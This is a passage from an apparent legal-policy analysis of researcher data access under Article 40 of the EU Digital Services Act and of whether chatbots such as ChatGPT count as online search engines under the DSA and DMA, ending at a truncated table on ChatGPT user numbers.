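The delegated regulation's preamble supports a broader interpretation. Its examples include users' profiles, the content each person saw, the data behind personalised recommendations, advertising prices, records of content moderation and the results of A/B tests, in which a company gives a new feature to randomly chosen users and compares them with users who do not have it. Coimisiún na Meán tells applicants that they may request "any type of data" if they meet the conditions. *Seeing in the dark* (Botero Arcila, Ramaciotti and Cabale, 2026) also argues for reading the access rules broadly.

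AlgorithmWatch's question shows why A/B tests are important. In an invented example, people click on a website after 60% of searches without an AI Overview but after only 40% of searches with one. The summaries may not have caused the whole difference, because Google may show them mostly for simple factual questions, after which fewer people would have clicked anyway. If Google had randomly switched the summaries off for some users, and those users clicked after 46% of the same kinds of searches, the summaries would have reduced clicks by six percentage points instead of 20.

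Google very probably ran tests like this before it introduced AI Overviews. The results would answer AlgorithmWatch's question much better than totals from ordinary use, but the group's published description of its request mentions only how many people visit websites and how many stay on Google. If the group did not ask for test results, it may need to submit a second application.

Meta's argument about new data is partly right. A provider can object that it does not have the requested data, and the delegated regulation's preamble allows for the possibility that the data do not exist. AlgorithmWatch therefore probably could not make Google run a new experiment. But this does not mean that Google need only share tables it has already made. If Google has a record of each search and each click, it has the data, even if nobody has yet added them up for German news sites. Adding them up takes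 some work, but so does nearly any other way of giving researchers access. The coordinators will have to decide when such work amounts to creating new data, and there is little in the rules to help them.

It is less clear whether researchers can get qualitative material, such as internal guidelines on which topics should not trigger an AI Overview, or notes from a meeting where staff discussed the effect on publishers. The preamble mentions data on content moderation "systems and processes", which go beyond numbers, and it does not exclude written documents. But meeting minutes are very different from the examples it gives, and a provider would almost certainly call them confidential. Annabell warns that if the companies' preference for numbers becomes the norm, it will push aside the kinds of social science and humanities research that depend on texts and context. For now, the Commission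 can find out why Google made a decision much more easily than researchers can, because it can demand an explanation.

### Data protection

Many useful requests involve personal data, for which applicants must show a legal basis under the GDPR. Under the delegated regulation, this can be a task in the public interest or a legitimate interest, with additional requirements for sensitive data such as health information. A reasoned request also legally obliges the provider to process any personal data needed to comply, so the provider cannot refuse simply because its users have not consented.

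The researchers have to assess the risks to the people in the data. If the risks are likely to be high, the GDPR requires a formal data protection impact assessment, and Coimisiún na Meán also recommends one when this is unclear. This may be easier for AlgorithmWatch than for most applicants, because totals for millions of searches need not contain anything about individuals. A project that follows what particular teenagers saw over several months would need far more protection.

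Researchers had hoped for more guidance from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). On 17 September 2026, the EDPB adopted the final version of its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), which has no section on Article 40. In its report on the 33 consultation responses, the EDPB (2026) acknowledged that people had noticed the gap and said it would address Article 40 separately. It does not seem to have done so yet.

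Coordinators may consult the data protection authorities but do not have to, and those authorities can still enforce the GDPR. A university could therefore receive data with a coordinator's approval and later face questions from a data protection authority. Careful universities may prefer to wait until another applicant has gone through the process.

### Results so far

The coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most were for data from social media platforms, on subjects such as illegal content, advertising and AI features. All 49 were still under assessment. According to a Commission official cited in Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026), regulators were getting closer to granting access after a difficult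 start.

Four months later, Weller told the Hamburg conference that the coordinators had still not approved any applications. She described several rounds of questions before they would consider approving one. This account of her talk is second-hand, but her institute works with applicants, so she would probably have known of an approval. No coordinator appears to have announced one since.

AlgorithmWatch does not seem to have published an outcome either. If Weller was right, Coimisiún na Meán had not approved AlgorithmWatch's application by mid-September, nearly seven months after the original deadline. It is unclear whether the regulator extended the deadline, asked for changes to the application or rejected it.

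Some delay was to be expected because the procedure is new and involves trade secrets and personal data on a very large scale. The coordinators also have good reason to be careful with the first approvals, which platforms may challenge in court. But they were slow to prepare. MLex's *Irish regulator clarifies application process for DSA researcher data access* (2026) reported new guidance for applicants on 20 February, just as the 80 working days for the earliest applications were running out. Most large platforms have their EU base in Ireland, so a slow start there holds up researchers across Europe.

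The platforms are not to blame for this part of the delay, because a provider has no duty to share data under Article 40(4) until it receives a reasoned request. Google had presumably not received one for AlgorithmWatch. The Commission can fine a platform that ignores such a request, and it has already fined X in a case about public data, but it cannot use those fines to make a national coordinator work faster.

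## Publicly accessible data and the disputes over it

Researchers can get publicly visible data without a regulator's approval. Article 40(12) of the DSA requires providers of very large online platforms and search engines to give researchers access "without undue delay" to data that are "publicly accessible in their online interface", in real time where possible. On a social network, these data include public posts and their like counts. The provision matters mainly for studies that need thousands or millions of these items, since a researcher could copy any single one by hand.

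This right has already led to a fine and two lawsuits, all concerning social networks. It is less clear what the provision means for search engines.

### Who can apply

Applicants must meet only four of the seven conditions for vetted researchers: independence from commercial interests, disclosure of funding, data protection and a need for the data. They do not have to belong to a research organisation or commit to publishing their results free of charge. The NGO in Berlin could therefore apply, even though it might struggle to qualify as a research organisation under Article 40(4).

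Research under Article 40(12) must also be about systemic risks in the EU. The article does not mention assessing the measures providers take against those risks, although a study of a risk will often show whether the measures work.

The most detailed interpretation of these rules is in the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), which concerns X, the social network formerly called Twitter. X had rejected applicants on the ground that their research was not "solely" about systemic risks in the EU. The Commission found this too narrow, as explained by Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*. A researcher may collect posts about elections around the world if the comparison helps to explain the risks to European ones. A provider also may not reject people because they have no affiliation or live outside the EU. (Marsh's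 organisation, AlgorithmWatch, has itself tried and failed to get data from X.)

Researchers apply directly to the company because Article 40(12) gives the Digital Services Coordinators no part in the decision. This makes some sense, since public data carry less risk than internal data and a long vetting procedure would conflict with the requirement to give access "without undue delay". But it also lets the company decide whether its own critics qualify. Seiling, Iglesias Keller and colleagues (2025), in *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act*, report that application forms range from 8 questions at Snap to 55 at Meta, which also asks for the applicant's date of birth. Some researchers had to narrow their projects repeatedly while the company put off a decision.

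### APIs and scraping

Many providers give access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a researcher's program request data in a structured form. The main alternative is scraping, in which a program loads the pages a user would see and copies the data from them. Some companies allow researchers to scrape if they ask first, while others forbid it in their terms of service.

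The DSA does not require access to be through an API. If a provider chooses to use one, the Commission objects to quotas that stop an eligible project from getting the data it needs, and to fees, at least where researchers have no free alternative. An API provides only the data the company includes in it. X acknowledged that its API lacked some publicly visible data, such as some data on job advertisements.

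X said it would consider letting researchers scrape if they asked for permission. The Commission replied that qualified researchers already have a right to the data, so making them wait for permission is an undue delay. Marsh and Seiling note that asking can still be sensible, because a company is less likely to block researchers it has accepted as qualified.

The Commission considers a contractual ban on scraping without permission to be "in direct contradiction with Article 40(12)" if it applies to researchers who qualify. It argues that these researchers need scraping to study recommendation and advertising systems, because it lets them test how those systems react to different users. X may still use technical checks to catch scrapers who do not qualify, so a researcher's program may be blocked and they may have to prove their eligibility afterwards. Researchers also have to comply with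 the GDPR, whatever the terms of service say.

The Commission relies partly on a recital here, as it did in its dispute with Google over anonymisation. Recital 98 says that providers "should not prevent" eligible researchers from using public data, whereas the article itself only requires them to "give access". The Commission's conclusion still seems right, because it would be strange if a company had to give researchers data but could sue them for collecting the same data themselves. But the decision binds only X and its owners, so researchers who scrape another platform against its terms might have to win the same argument in court.

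### The fine against X

Until spring 2023, Twitter (now X) let academics download up to 10 million posts a month for free. It ended that programme without replacing it. When the DSA's special duties began to apply to X on 28 August 2023, researchers had to buy access on the same terms as businesses, paying $100 for 10,000 posts a month or $5,000 for a million. Between April and November of that year, researchers stopped or cancelled more than 100 projects. X said that researchers could also have written to a general email address, but none of the researchers the Commission interviewed knew about this option.

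X introduced an application form in November 2023, after the Commission had asked about researcher access. X received 143 applications by the end of the year and approved none before 26 January 2024. By May, it had accepted 4.7% of applications, according to Marsh and Seiling, and three employees were working on applications part-time. Successful applicants could download a million posts a month, a tenth of the old limit. One researcher asked for more in March 2024 and apparently still had no decision in late September.

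The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, the first fine under the DSA. Of this, €40 million was for the failures on researcher access, and the rest was for misleading "verified" badges and a poor advertising database. However, the Commission accepted X's position on how long access should last, and said it could not separately prove that X's practices had discouraged researchers from applying.

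X has since agreed to change its practices. Under the plan described in the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026), X will give eligible researchers free access, process applications faster and stop forbidding them to scrape public data. It has six months from mid-July 2026 to make these changes and must then submit an independent audit. The Commission accepted the plan after clarifying several points, although the board of national regulators had called it insufficient, mainly because of how X proposed to organise the audit.

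Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) point out in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* that X has agreed not to prohibit scraping by contract but has not agreed to stop blocking it by technical means.

X.AI Holdings, one of the companies the Commission fined, has asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. One of the company's eight arguments is that the Commission interpreted Article 40(12) too broadly, according to EUR-Lex's *Action brought on 16 February 2026* (2026). The United States has announced that it will join the challenge, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. The court does not appear to have ruled yet. If it agrees with X.AI Holdings, researchers could lose much of the protection that the Commission's interpretation gives them.

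### Incomplete data from Meta and TikTok

In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Facebook, Instagram (both owned by Meta) and TikTok had overly burdensome procedures and tools for requesting public data, and that researchers often got partial or unreliable data. A company can respond to preliminary findings before the Commission makes a final decision, or offer binding commitments to avoid a fine.

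According to Brandstätter and Newman (2025), in *X fined €120m for breach of EU’s Digital Services Act*, TikTok made binding commitments that December, but they concern advertising. The Commission does not seem to have made a final decision on researcher access at either company.

During the 2024 American and 2025 German elections, Bekavac and Palmieri ran test accounts on Instagram and TikTok, recorded every post the two services recommended, and then looked for the same posts in the companies' research tools. Meta's tool excluded accounts with too few followers, which removed 49% of the Instagram posts. On TikTok, between 18 and 23% of the posts became unavailable within weeks, and the share was about twice as high for political posts.

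The tools also left out much of the information about each post. TikTok sent 186 items of data about a post to a user's browser but only 32 to researchers. The missing items included labels for moderation and AI-generated content, which researchers would need to study how the platform handles risks.

The exact percentages depend on what the test accounts saw, so they may not hold for ordinary users. They also do not prove a breach, because the DSA does not define "publicly accessible". Meta might argue that a post by someone with few followers is not public, but that argument would be weak if Instagram had recommended the post to strangers. Scraping matters even where a company offers an API, since Bekavac and Palmieri could find the gaps only by collecting the posts independently.

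### Democracy Reporting International against X

Democracy Reporting International (DRI), a non-profit in Berlin that studies elections, has taken X to court twice. It first asked X for data in April 2024. X asked several rounds of questions and confirmed on 28 November that it had rejected the application. DRI applied again in January 2025, this time only for data on the German federal election, and went to court on 4 February. A judge ordered X two days later, without hearing it first, to give DRI immediate access to the data until 25 February, two days after the vote.

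X objected, and on 13 May the same court revoked the order. In its *Ruling on Case No. 41 O 140/25 ev* (2025), Berlin Regional Court II accepted that DRI could sue in Berlin, because the lack of data prevented its research there. But the court found that the case had not been urgent enough for an interim order, because DRI had known about the rejection since November and had waited too long. The court did not decide whether X had to provide the data, and DRI had to pay the costs.

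DRI moved faster the second time. In November 2025, it asked X for data on the Hungarian election of April 2026. X refused on 12 December, and DRI sued five days later. A different judge at the same court dismissed the case, ruling that DRI could not sue in Berlin. DRI appealed to the Kammergericht, Berlin's higher regional court. On 17 February 2026, the Kammergericht ordered X to give DRI access to public data through X's API, with no quota, until 30 June.

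Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026), in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*, describe this as the first time that an appeal court had dealt with Article 40. They work for DRI and the legal organisation that supported its case, so they naturally stress how much they won. The Kammergericht did decide several important points in their favour:

- Article 40(12) gives researchers a right that they can enforce in court themselves.
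- An organisation can be a "researcher", and having political aims does not disqualify it.
- Researchers can sue where they are based, not only where the company is.

The last point could matter most in practice, because lawsuits are expensive in Ireland, where most large platforms are based. On the Kammergericht's reasoning, the university lab in Leuven could sue Google in Belgium. But neither a Belgian court nor another German court would have to agree. The ruling was also interim, and X has asked for full proceedings. The EU's courts have not yet clarified whether private parties can enforce the DSA, and the Kammergericht did not refer the case to them because it was too urgent.

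### What is public on a results page?

Everyone who opens a public post on X sees the same post, but a search engine creates a results page for each search, and that page can depend on the person's location, language and previous searches. A particular results page may never appear again in exactly the same form.

Suppose the lab in Leuven wants to know which websites Google recommends for health questions. It plans to enter 200 questions a day from each of three cities for 30 days, producing 18,000 results pages. Anyone could view one of these pages, but the lab would learn almost nothing from just one. Google might object that the other 17,999 do not exist until the lab's program requests them, so Google would be producing new data rather than sharing existing data.

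In its X decision, the Commission considers that providers must give access to all the public data a project needs, and it specifically defends testing how a system reacts to different inputs. X also assembles a new feed for each user, so generating a page on request should not stop it from being public. The lab can therefore probably collect all 18,000 pages under Article 40(12) if it can explain why it needs so many.

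It probably could not demand the pages that Google has shown to other people. Bekavac and Palmieri want "publicly accessible" to include everything that a platform recommends to its users, along with all the data it sends to their devices. That works fairly well for a recommended post, which was public before Instagram showed it to anyone. It is harder to apply to a whole results page, because the combination of links might reveal something about the person who searched. The lab could imitate a user in Ghent by searching from there with a new account, or ask volunteers to donate their pages. (Chatbot answers raise a similar problem, since people usually receive them in private conversations.)

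Recital 98 gives "aggregated interactions" with public content as an example of public data, including the number of reactions, shares and comments. X cited this to argue that researchers should get only aggregates, but the Commission answered that aggregates are just an example. Social networks display most of these counts next to a post. Google does not show how many people saw or clicked on a search result, so those counts do not seem to be accessible "in their online interface". A researcher who wants them would need to use Article 40(4), the route AlgorithmWatch took for its study of AI Overviews.

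Social media posts often stay online for a while, but past search results pages are not publicly available. Researchers cannot go back and check what Google would have shown during a health scare a month ago, though Google may have records. A delay of a few weeks can therefore ruin a study of search results, even if the company eventually grants access.

### What Google and Microsoft offer

Google's Researcher Program covers public data from Google Search and other services. Approved applicants have been able to retrieve search results through an API, up to a quota. It is unclear how closely these results match what users see, particularly whether they include AI Overviews and ads. If they include only the ordinary links, researchers could study which health websites Google ranks highly but not the health advice in its AI Overviews.

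Less is known about what Microsoft offers for Bing. It accepts applications from researchers, but it shut down its commercial Bing Search API in August 2025, which removed a simple way to collect results in bulk. On paper, Google's programme therefore looks more useful for a study like the lab's. Nobody seems to have compared either company's data with results pages, as Bekavac and Palmieri did for Instagram and TikTok. An independent test like theirs would show whether the two programmes are good enough.

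In December 2025, the Commission listed X, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, AliExpress and Temu as facing proceedings over Article 40(12), but not Google or Microsoft. Their absence does not show that they comply, because far fewer people have studied the risks of search engines. Bruns reports that Weller, in her Hamburg keynote, encouraged search researchers to request data under the DSA and combine it with scraped data and donations from users. For the lab, that would mean applying to Google while independently collecting some results pages to check the data Google sends.

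## Whether a chatbot is an online search engine

The lab in Leuven may want to put its health questions to ChatGPT as well as Google, but Article 40 of the DSA can help it get data from OpenAI only if ChatGPT is a very large platform or search engine. The chatbot company in Paris can apply for Google's data under the DMA only if it provides an online search engine. Lawyers have argued since 2023 about whether chatbots fit the two laws' definitions of a search engine. The Commission decided in July and August 2026 that they can, but no court seems to have ruled on this yet.

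### The two definitions

The DMA takes its definition of an online search engine from Article 2(5) of Regulation 2019/1150, which governs how online platforms and search engines treat the businesses that depend on them. (*Article 2 Definitions* gives the text from the copy of this law that the UK kept after leaving the EU.) The definition in Article 3(j) of the DSA, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 3) — General Provisions*, differs only in the type of service.

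| Element | Words of the law | Dispute about chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Type of service | "a digital service" (Regulation 2019/1150); "an intermediary service" (DSA) | Can a service that writes its own text be an intermediary? |
| Searching | "allows users to input queries in order to perform searches" | Do people use chatbots in order to search? |
| Reach | "in principle, all websites, or all websites in a particular language" | Does a chatbot search enough of the web? |
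| Query | "any subject", by "keyword, voice request, phrase or other input" | Does it matter what the user wants to do with the answer? |
| Results | "results in any format" with information related to the request | Is a composed answer a search result? |

Neither definition mentions links, a ranked list or an index. However, policy researchers Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) point out in *Between search and platform* that the DSA refers to indexed information when it defines the active users of a search engine. They take this as a sign that the legislature expected search engines to have an index, but not as a requirement that they have one.

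The DMA's definition of an online search engine may also have to be moved to another law, because the DMA takes it from Regulation 2019/1150. The Commission has proposed repealing that regulation as part of a wider simplification of digital laws, according to Wolters Kluwer's April post.

### Searching all websites

ChatGPT could not search the web when it first came out, so the early debate was partly about a product that was still changing. Vermeulen and Lemoine argued in a 2023 paper that a forthcoming version with web access would let people search "in principle, all websites". ChatGPT now includes search as standard, and people can make it their browser's default search engine. Vermeulen and Lemoine add that OpenAI's transparency reports have treated ChatGPT as subject to the DSA's general rules for search engines since 2024. It would therefore be awkward for OpenAI to deny that it provides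 a search engine.

ChatGPT does not cover the whole web, since website owners can keep their pages out of its search results, but Lorente and Gardhouse point out that Google does not cover it either. Google indexes about 400 billion documents, while the web has trillions of pages. The words "in principle" allow for such gaps, but an airline's chatbot that searches only the airline's own help pages would still not qualify as a search engine.

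A chatbot company may also get search results from another company. OpenAI says ChatGPT search relies partly on other search providers. But most of Google's challengers, including traditional search engines, buy at least some of their results from a larger company, according to PPC Land's account of the July decision. If buying results disqualified a company, Article 6(11) would exclude many of the businesses it is meant to help.

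In that decision, the Commission says that a chatbot's search component "does not differ from that of traditional OSEs" (online search engines), because it crawls and indexes the web, processes queries, and retrieves and ranks pages. This description fits one unnamed company well, because it is building a search engine that should answer about 80% of its traffic from its own index. The description is less accurate for a chatbot that buys all its results, although the definition of an online search engine does not require a company to crawl or index anything itself.

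### Search engine or virtual assistant?

Alphabet told the Commission that chatbots with search functions are virtual assistants, which the DMA lists as a separate type of core platform service. In April 2026, it submitted a paper titled "Art. 6(11) does not require Google to support GenAI grounding". If Alphabet were right, chatbot companies could not use Article 6(11) to get Google's data unless they also ran a conventional search engine.

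Under the DMA, a virtual assistant is software that can process "demands, tasks or questions" and, on that basis, gives access to other services or controls connected devices. A chatbot works as a virtual assistant when a user asks it to book a bicycle repair and it does so through the shop's booking system. If the user asks which shops are open today and the chatbot searches the web, it is doing what a search engine does.

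Nothing in the two definitions prevents a product from meeting both. The Commission's measures require Google to share data with the provider of an online search engine (OSE) "even if the OSE is provided as part of a broader service". So even if Alphabet is right that a chatbot is a virtual assistant, the chatbot could still contain a search engine.

Alphabet also argued that people use chatbots for different purposes. The Commission answered that "any subject" refers to the topic of a query, not the user's intent. That is a sensible reading of those two words, but the definition also says "in order to perform searches", which sounds more like a reference to purpose. The Wolters Kluwer critic relies on this phrase. She argues that many chatbots do not let people enter queries specifically to search all websites. She describes ChatGPT as a conversational assistant with search as a secondary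 feature, but calls Perplexity a search engine with citations.

The definition of an online search engine probably concerns what a service "allows" users to do, so a chatbot that searches the web on request can qualify even if people mostly ask it to rewrite emails. Google remains a search engine even though people also use it as a calculator and a dictionary.

A user's message to a chatbot can presumably count as a query, even though the model writes the query that reaches the index. Google also changes users' queries, and the law accepts any "other input". The Commission used those words to include photo searches through Google Lens.

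Alphabet's remaining argument was that chatbots cannot answer navigational queries, in which someone types a website's name to get to it. The Commission replied that chatbots often include links, supply them when asked, and can be set up to behave like a conventional search engine. It gave the example of a custom instruction telling a chatbot to return a site's main link whenever the user enters only the site's name. Few people are likely to write such an instruction, so the example is weak evidence of how people ordinarily use chatbots. But even if chatbots could not answer navigational queries, Alphabet's objection would be weak, because the definition does not mention them.

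Google has made a similar argument in Britain, where the competition regulator had proposed leaving AI assistants out of its category of "general search". Google (2025) agreed, saying that Gemini differs from Google Search in its branding, uses and way of making money, and that being an access point to Google Search was not enough to make Gemini part of it. Britain has its own law, so this does not help to interpret the EU definitions, but it shows that Google has two reasons to want chatbots and search treated separately. The distinction would keep its data from rival chatbots in the EU and stop British rules for Google Search from applying to Gemini.

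### An answer instead of a list of links

A chatbot usually composes a single answer, but the legal definition of a search engine covers results "in any format". A February 2026 Verfassungsblog article argued that this wording does not require links, and that chatbots supply their sources on request anyway.

The DMA gives further support that does not depend on a broad reading of "format". It defines search results to include "a direct answer", and its definition of ranking applies even if the service presents only one result. The legislature had presumably seen Google answer simple questions at the top of its results page and wanted the law to cover such answers.

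The EU's later AI Act is more explicit. According to Lorente and Gardhouse, its recital 119 says that AI systems may be used to provide online search engines. The recital describes a chatbot that searches the web and uses what it finds to "generate a single output that combines different sources of information". A recital in one law cannot change a definition in another, but this one is good evidence that the legislature did not consider chatbots and online search engines mutually exclusive.

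Conventional search has also become more like a chatbot. According to Wolters Kluwer's post, up to 65% of searches on search engines end without a click on any link, compared with 82% on ChatGPT's search and 93% on Perplexity. If a service didn't count as a search engine when most of its searches ended this way, Google Search might not qualify either.

The critic nevertheless found the Commission's explanation insufficient. In April, she wrote that chatbots and search engines may meet the same need but present information very differently, and asked the Commission to explain why Article 6(11) should cover both. In July, after the final measures came out, Wolters Kluwer published her complaint that the Commission still had not clarified why the services were comparable. She wrote this before the full reasoning was available, which includes the Commission's replies about the services' purpose,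 navigational queries and the search component.

Those replies address most of her point about the definition, but less of her economic one. She doubts that chatbots benefit from user data the way search engines do. Google's data might help chatbots so much that they pull further ahead of small search engines, and the EU could replace one dominant company with another whose economics regulators understand less well. This is a reasonable worry, especially for a small search engine with no chatbot, but the definition does not depend on whether two services are economically comparable. The Commission made a similar observation about the responses to its consultation, most of which discussed whether chatbots should receive the data and barely addressed the legal definition.

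### Host, platform or neither

Under the DSA, a search engine must also be an intermediary service. The law's preamble lists three main types. "Mere conduit" services carry information, as an internet connection does. "Caching" services keep temporary copies to make transmission more efficient. "Hosting" services store information that users provide, at the users' request.

Search engines do not fit easily into any of the DSA's three categories of intermediary service (mere conduit, caching and hosting). Botero Arcila made this point in a 2023 paper on ChatGPT and concluded that hosting was the closest match. During the negotiations on the DSA, the Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, wanted to name search engines expressly and give them the same protection from liability as caching services. This was left out of the final law, so the question remained open.

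Hacker and colleagues argued in another 2023 paper that a large generative model cannot be a host, because its users ask for information but the model produces it. They also cited an EU Court of Justice judgment that a service can lose a host's legal protection if it stops being neutral, for example by promoting what its users have posted. A service that writes the text itself is even less neutral. On this view, a standalone chatbot might be neither a host nor a platform, and might fall outside the DSA altogether.

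Lorente and Gardhouse accept that ChatGPT's answers do not make it a host, but say that the prompts do, because users provide them and ChatGPT stores them so that people can continue a conversation later. Verfassungsblog makes a similar argument about stored feedback. The argument fits someone who returns to the same conversation for weeks, but it seems strained for someone who asks a single question and leaves, since that person wants an answer and probably doesn't care whether OpenAI keeps the question.

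But much the same problem affects Google Search, which the Commission designated under the DSA long before ChatGPT. Article 3(j) defines a search engine as an intermediary service, so the legislature must have thought that at least ordinary search engines were intermediaries. Google Search now generates text too, in its AI Overviews. A court could still treat a product that mainly generates text differently, but it would then have to explain how to classify AI Overviews.

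ChatGPT might also be an online platform, which is a host that disseminates its users' information to the public at their request. Reddit and Roblox, the other two services that the Commission designated in August, easily fit this definition. The law firm Burges Salmon says their designations follow "familiar logic", because their users share content with the public on a large scale.

ChatGPT's private conversations do not meet this test, which requires information to be available to a potentially unlimited number of people. Users can share a conversation through a link, but Lorente and Gardhouse do not think that is enough without a public directory or feed. They have a stronger argument that custom GPTs meet the test. These are versions of ChatGPT that paying users set up with their own instructions and files. The creator can make one public, and any registered user can then find it. Lorente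 and Gardhouse therefore consider ChatGPT a hybrid of a search engine and a platform.

OpenAI could answer with recital 13 of the DSA, under which a host is not a platform if sharing with the public is only a minor feature that cannot work without the main service. The recital's example is the comments section of an online newspaper. Custom GPTs cannot work without ChatGPT, so the dispute would be about whether they are a minor feature. That depends on how many people use them, which nobody outside OpenAI seems to know.

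### One product that searches and converses

The Commission also calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", but it seems to use the term differently, to mean a product that sometimes searches the web and sometimes answers without searching. Lorente and Gardhouse cite a 2025 estimate that ChatGPT uses search for 46% of queries and so answers the rest without it.

Digital Watch's *EU considers classifying ChatGPT as a search engine under the DSA* explained that, before the designation, the Commission had to decide whether to treat the live search function as a separate service or as part of ChatGPT. Separating it would have followed the definition of an online search engine more closely, but it would have been artificial, because people type everything into the same box and often do not know in advance whether ChatGPT will search.

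The Commission designated the whole ChatGPT product as an online search engine. In *Europe Has Decided ChatGPT Is a Search Engine*, the technology commentator Hoeijmakers (2026) writes that the Commission considers ChatGPT to qualify because it can respond to prompts and queries, including by searching the web. He adds that this does not make every answer a search result, and that the exact limits were still unclear on 1 September, when he was writing, because the Commission had not yet published the full decision.

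Vermeulen and Lemoine consider this consistent with earlier designations and mention Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not for its messaging service. The comparison can also support the opposite conclusion. If the Commission could distinguish between two functions of Snapchat, it could perhaps distinguish between two functions of ChatGPT. Snapchat's messages and public posts are easier to tell apart, however, than two consecutive answers in one conversation. (Whether OpenAI's duties cover answers without a search is a separate question from whether ChatGPT is a search engine.)

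The DMA decision avoids much of this difficulty. The Commission only has to establish whether the product contains a search engine, and the decision limits the use of Google's data to improving search. The Commission therefore doesn't need to address the rest of the chatbot. Under the DSA, it had to impose duties on a named service, and it chose the one that people actually use.

### Five hard cases

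In the table, "law" means a binding Commission decision supports the answer, though the EU courts could still overturn that decision. "Inference" means the answer comes from the wording of the definitions or from less formal statements.

| Service | Is it a search engine? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A model with no web access | Probably not | Inference |
| A chatbot that decides when to search | Yes | Law for ChatGPT under the DSA and for access to Google's data under the DMA; inference for other chatbots under the DSA |
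| An answer engine that always searches | Yes | Law for access to Google's data; inference under the DSA |
| An assistant inside a social network | Possibly under the DMA; under the DSA, perhaps only part of the network | Inference |
| A model available only through a developer interface | Probably not without web search; unclear with it | Inference |

Lorente and Gardhouse argue that even a model without web access could count as a search engine, because it learned from much of the internet and answers the same questions as a search engine. They cite research suggesting that models retrieve some facts from their internal representations in a fairly simple way, and they warn against defining search too formally.

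Calling a model that does not search websites an online search engine stretches the definition too far, because the law refers to searches of websites. Asking a well-read friend is not a web search either, even if the friend can answer many questions about things that are on the web. Recital 119 of the AI Act supports this narrower reading, because it describes chatbots as search engines "to the extent that" they search the web. The Commission's reasoning in the DMA decision also depends on the search component, which such a model lacks.

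**Search when the model chooses.** ChatGPT works this way, and the Commission's decision settles its status for now. The definition requires a service to allow searches but sets no minimum share of prompts that must lead to one. A chatbot that searched for only 2% of prompts might therefore qualify too, though a court might be reluctant to classify the whole product by a feature used so rarely. If an employer turned off web search for its staff, their version would be closer to the first case.

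**An answer engine that always searches** is the easiest case, because it doesn't matter whether the definition depends on what the service allows or on what its users want. Even Wolters Kluwer's critic describes Perplexity as a search engine. A small answer engine would also meet the DSA definition, but would not have the extra duties of a very large one.

A chatbot built into a social network may be treated differently from a standalone one. In February 2026, a Commission official told the news agency Agence Europe that ChatGPT is like a search engine because it can direct people to a website, but that "the conclusion would have been different" if it had been part of a social network, as Grok is part of X. *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’* (Stieffatre, 2026) does not name the official, and the remark has no legal force.

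The official probably meant that the Commission could regulate such an assistant as part of the network. The Commission had said in October 2025 that large AI models could fall under the DSA if they were integrated into a service it had already designated. But the definition of a search engine has no exception for assistants inside other products. If the assistant also searched the web in its own app, it could be a search engine in the app and a feature of a platform on the network. Being part of a broader service expressly does not disqualify a search function under the DMA, so the provider might be able to get Google's data for that function both in the app and on the network.

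Many companies pay for access to a language model and build it into their own products. Their software sends text to the model and receives text back through a developer interface, and the public never deals with the model's provider. Hoeijmakers notes that the designation of ChatGPT does not automatically cover OpenAI's developer interface or its coding tool, Codex.

If the interface offers only the model, the answer should be the same as in the first case. If it also offers web search, a developer can enter a query about anything and get results from across the web, which looks a lot like what the definition describes. Regulation 2019/1150 defines the provider of a search engine as someone who offers it "to consumers", and developers who use the interface for work are not consumers. But the DMA borrows only the definition of the search engine, not of its provider, so this does not settle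 whether the interface is a search engine under the DMA.

If a travel company uses the interface to build a chatbot that searches the whole web for its customers, the travel company seems a more natural provider of that search engine than the model's supplier. The customers use the travel company's product and may not know whose model is behind it. This would be consistent with how a small search engine that buys its results from a larger one is usually treated, as a search engine in its own right. A regulator might take a different view if one company supplied both the model and the search for hundreds of such chatbots, since each chatbot might be too small for the DSA's stricter rules.

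## User thresholds and the designation of chatbots

The DSA and the DMA both use a threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU, but the DMA adds conditions about money, business users and time. ChatGPT passed the DSA threshold in 2025, whereas OpenAI probably cannot meet all the DMA's numerical conditions before the end of 2027.

### Who counts as a user under the DSA

Every provider of a search engine must publish its average number of monthly "active recipients" in the EU at least once every six months. The average covers the previous six months. If the average is 45 million or more, the Commission must designate the service, but the DSA sets no deadline for doing so.

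An active recipient of a search engine is someone who has submitted a query and seen indexed information in response. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* points to recital 77 of the DSA and 2023 Commission guidance for the details. Under the recital, each person counts once, however many searches they make. Providers should try not to count someone twice for using both a phone and a laptop, but they do not have to track people to avoid this.

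Suppose the woman in Ghent asks ChatGPT in early March to rewrite a letter to her landlord, and it answers without searching the web. She has used ChatGPT but does not yet count, because she has not seen any indexed information. A week later she asks who can mend her bicycle chain, and ChatGPT searches the web. She now counts once for March, however many more searches follow that month.

When OpenAI published a user figure in October 2025, it said that the number covered people using ChatGPT's search capability and "not ChatGPT use as a whole" (Euronews, 2025). Vermeulen and Lemoine call these people "only a slice" of ChatGPT's users in the EU. OpenAI does not appear to publish an EU figure for the whole product.

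This follows the DSA's definition closely, but it is a little odd now that the Commission has designated the whole of ChatGPT. Arguably, everyone who uses the designated service should count. ChatGPT is far above the threshold either way, but the choice would matter for a chatbot with 60 million monthly users in the EU, of whom only 35 million ever triggered a search.

Earlier designations suggest that which users count towards the threshold depends partly on the provider's records. The Commission designated WhatsApp on the basis of its Channels feature alone, which had 51.7 million users, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). The Commission's list of designated services gives Zalando 74.5 million monthly users for retail but only 26.8 million for third-party content, the part that makes it a platform. The EU's General Court upheld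 Zalando's designation in September 2025 because the company could not show which users had seen only its own goods. A chatbot provider therefore has a good case for counting only users who search if it can separate them from the others, but may otherwise have to count everyone.

### From 11 million to 186 million

| Six-month period | Average monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU |
|---|---|
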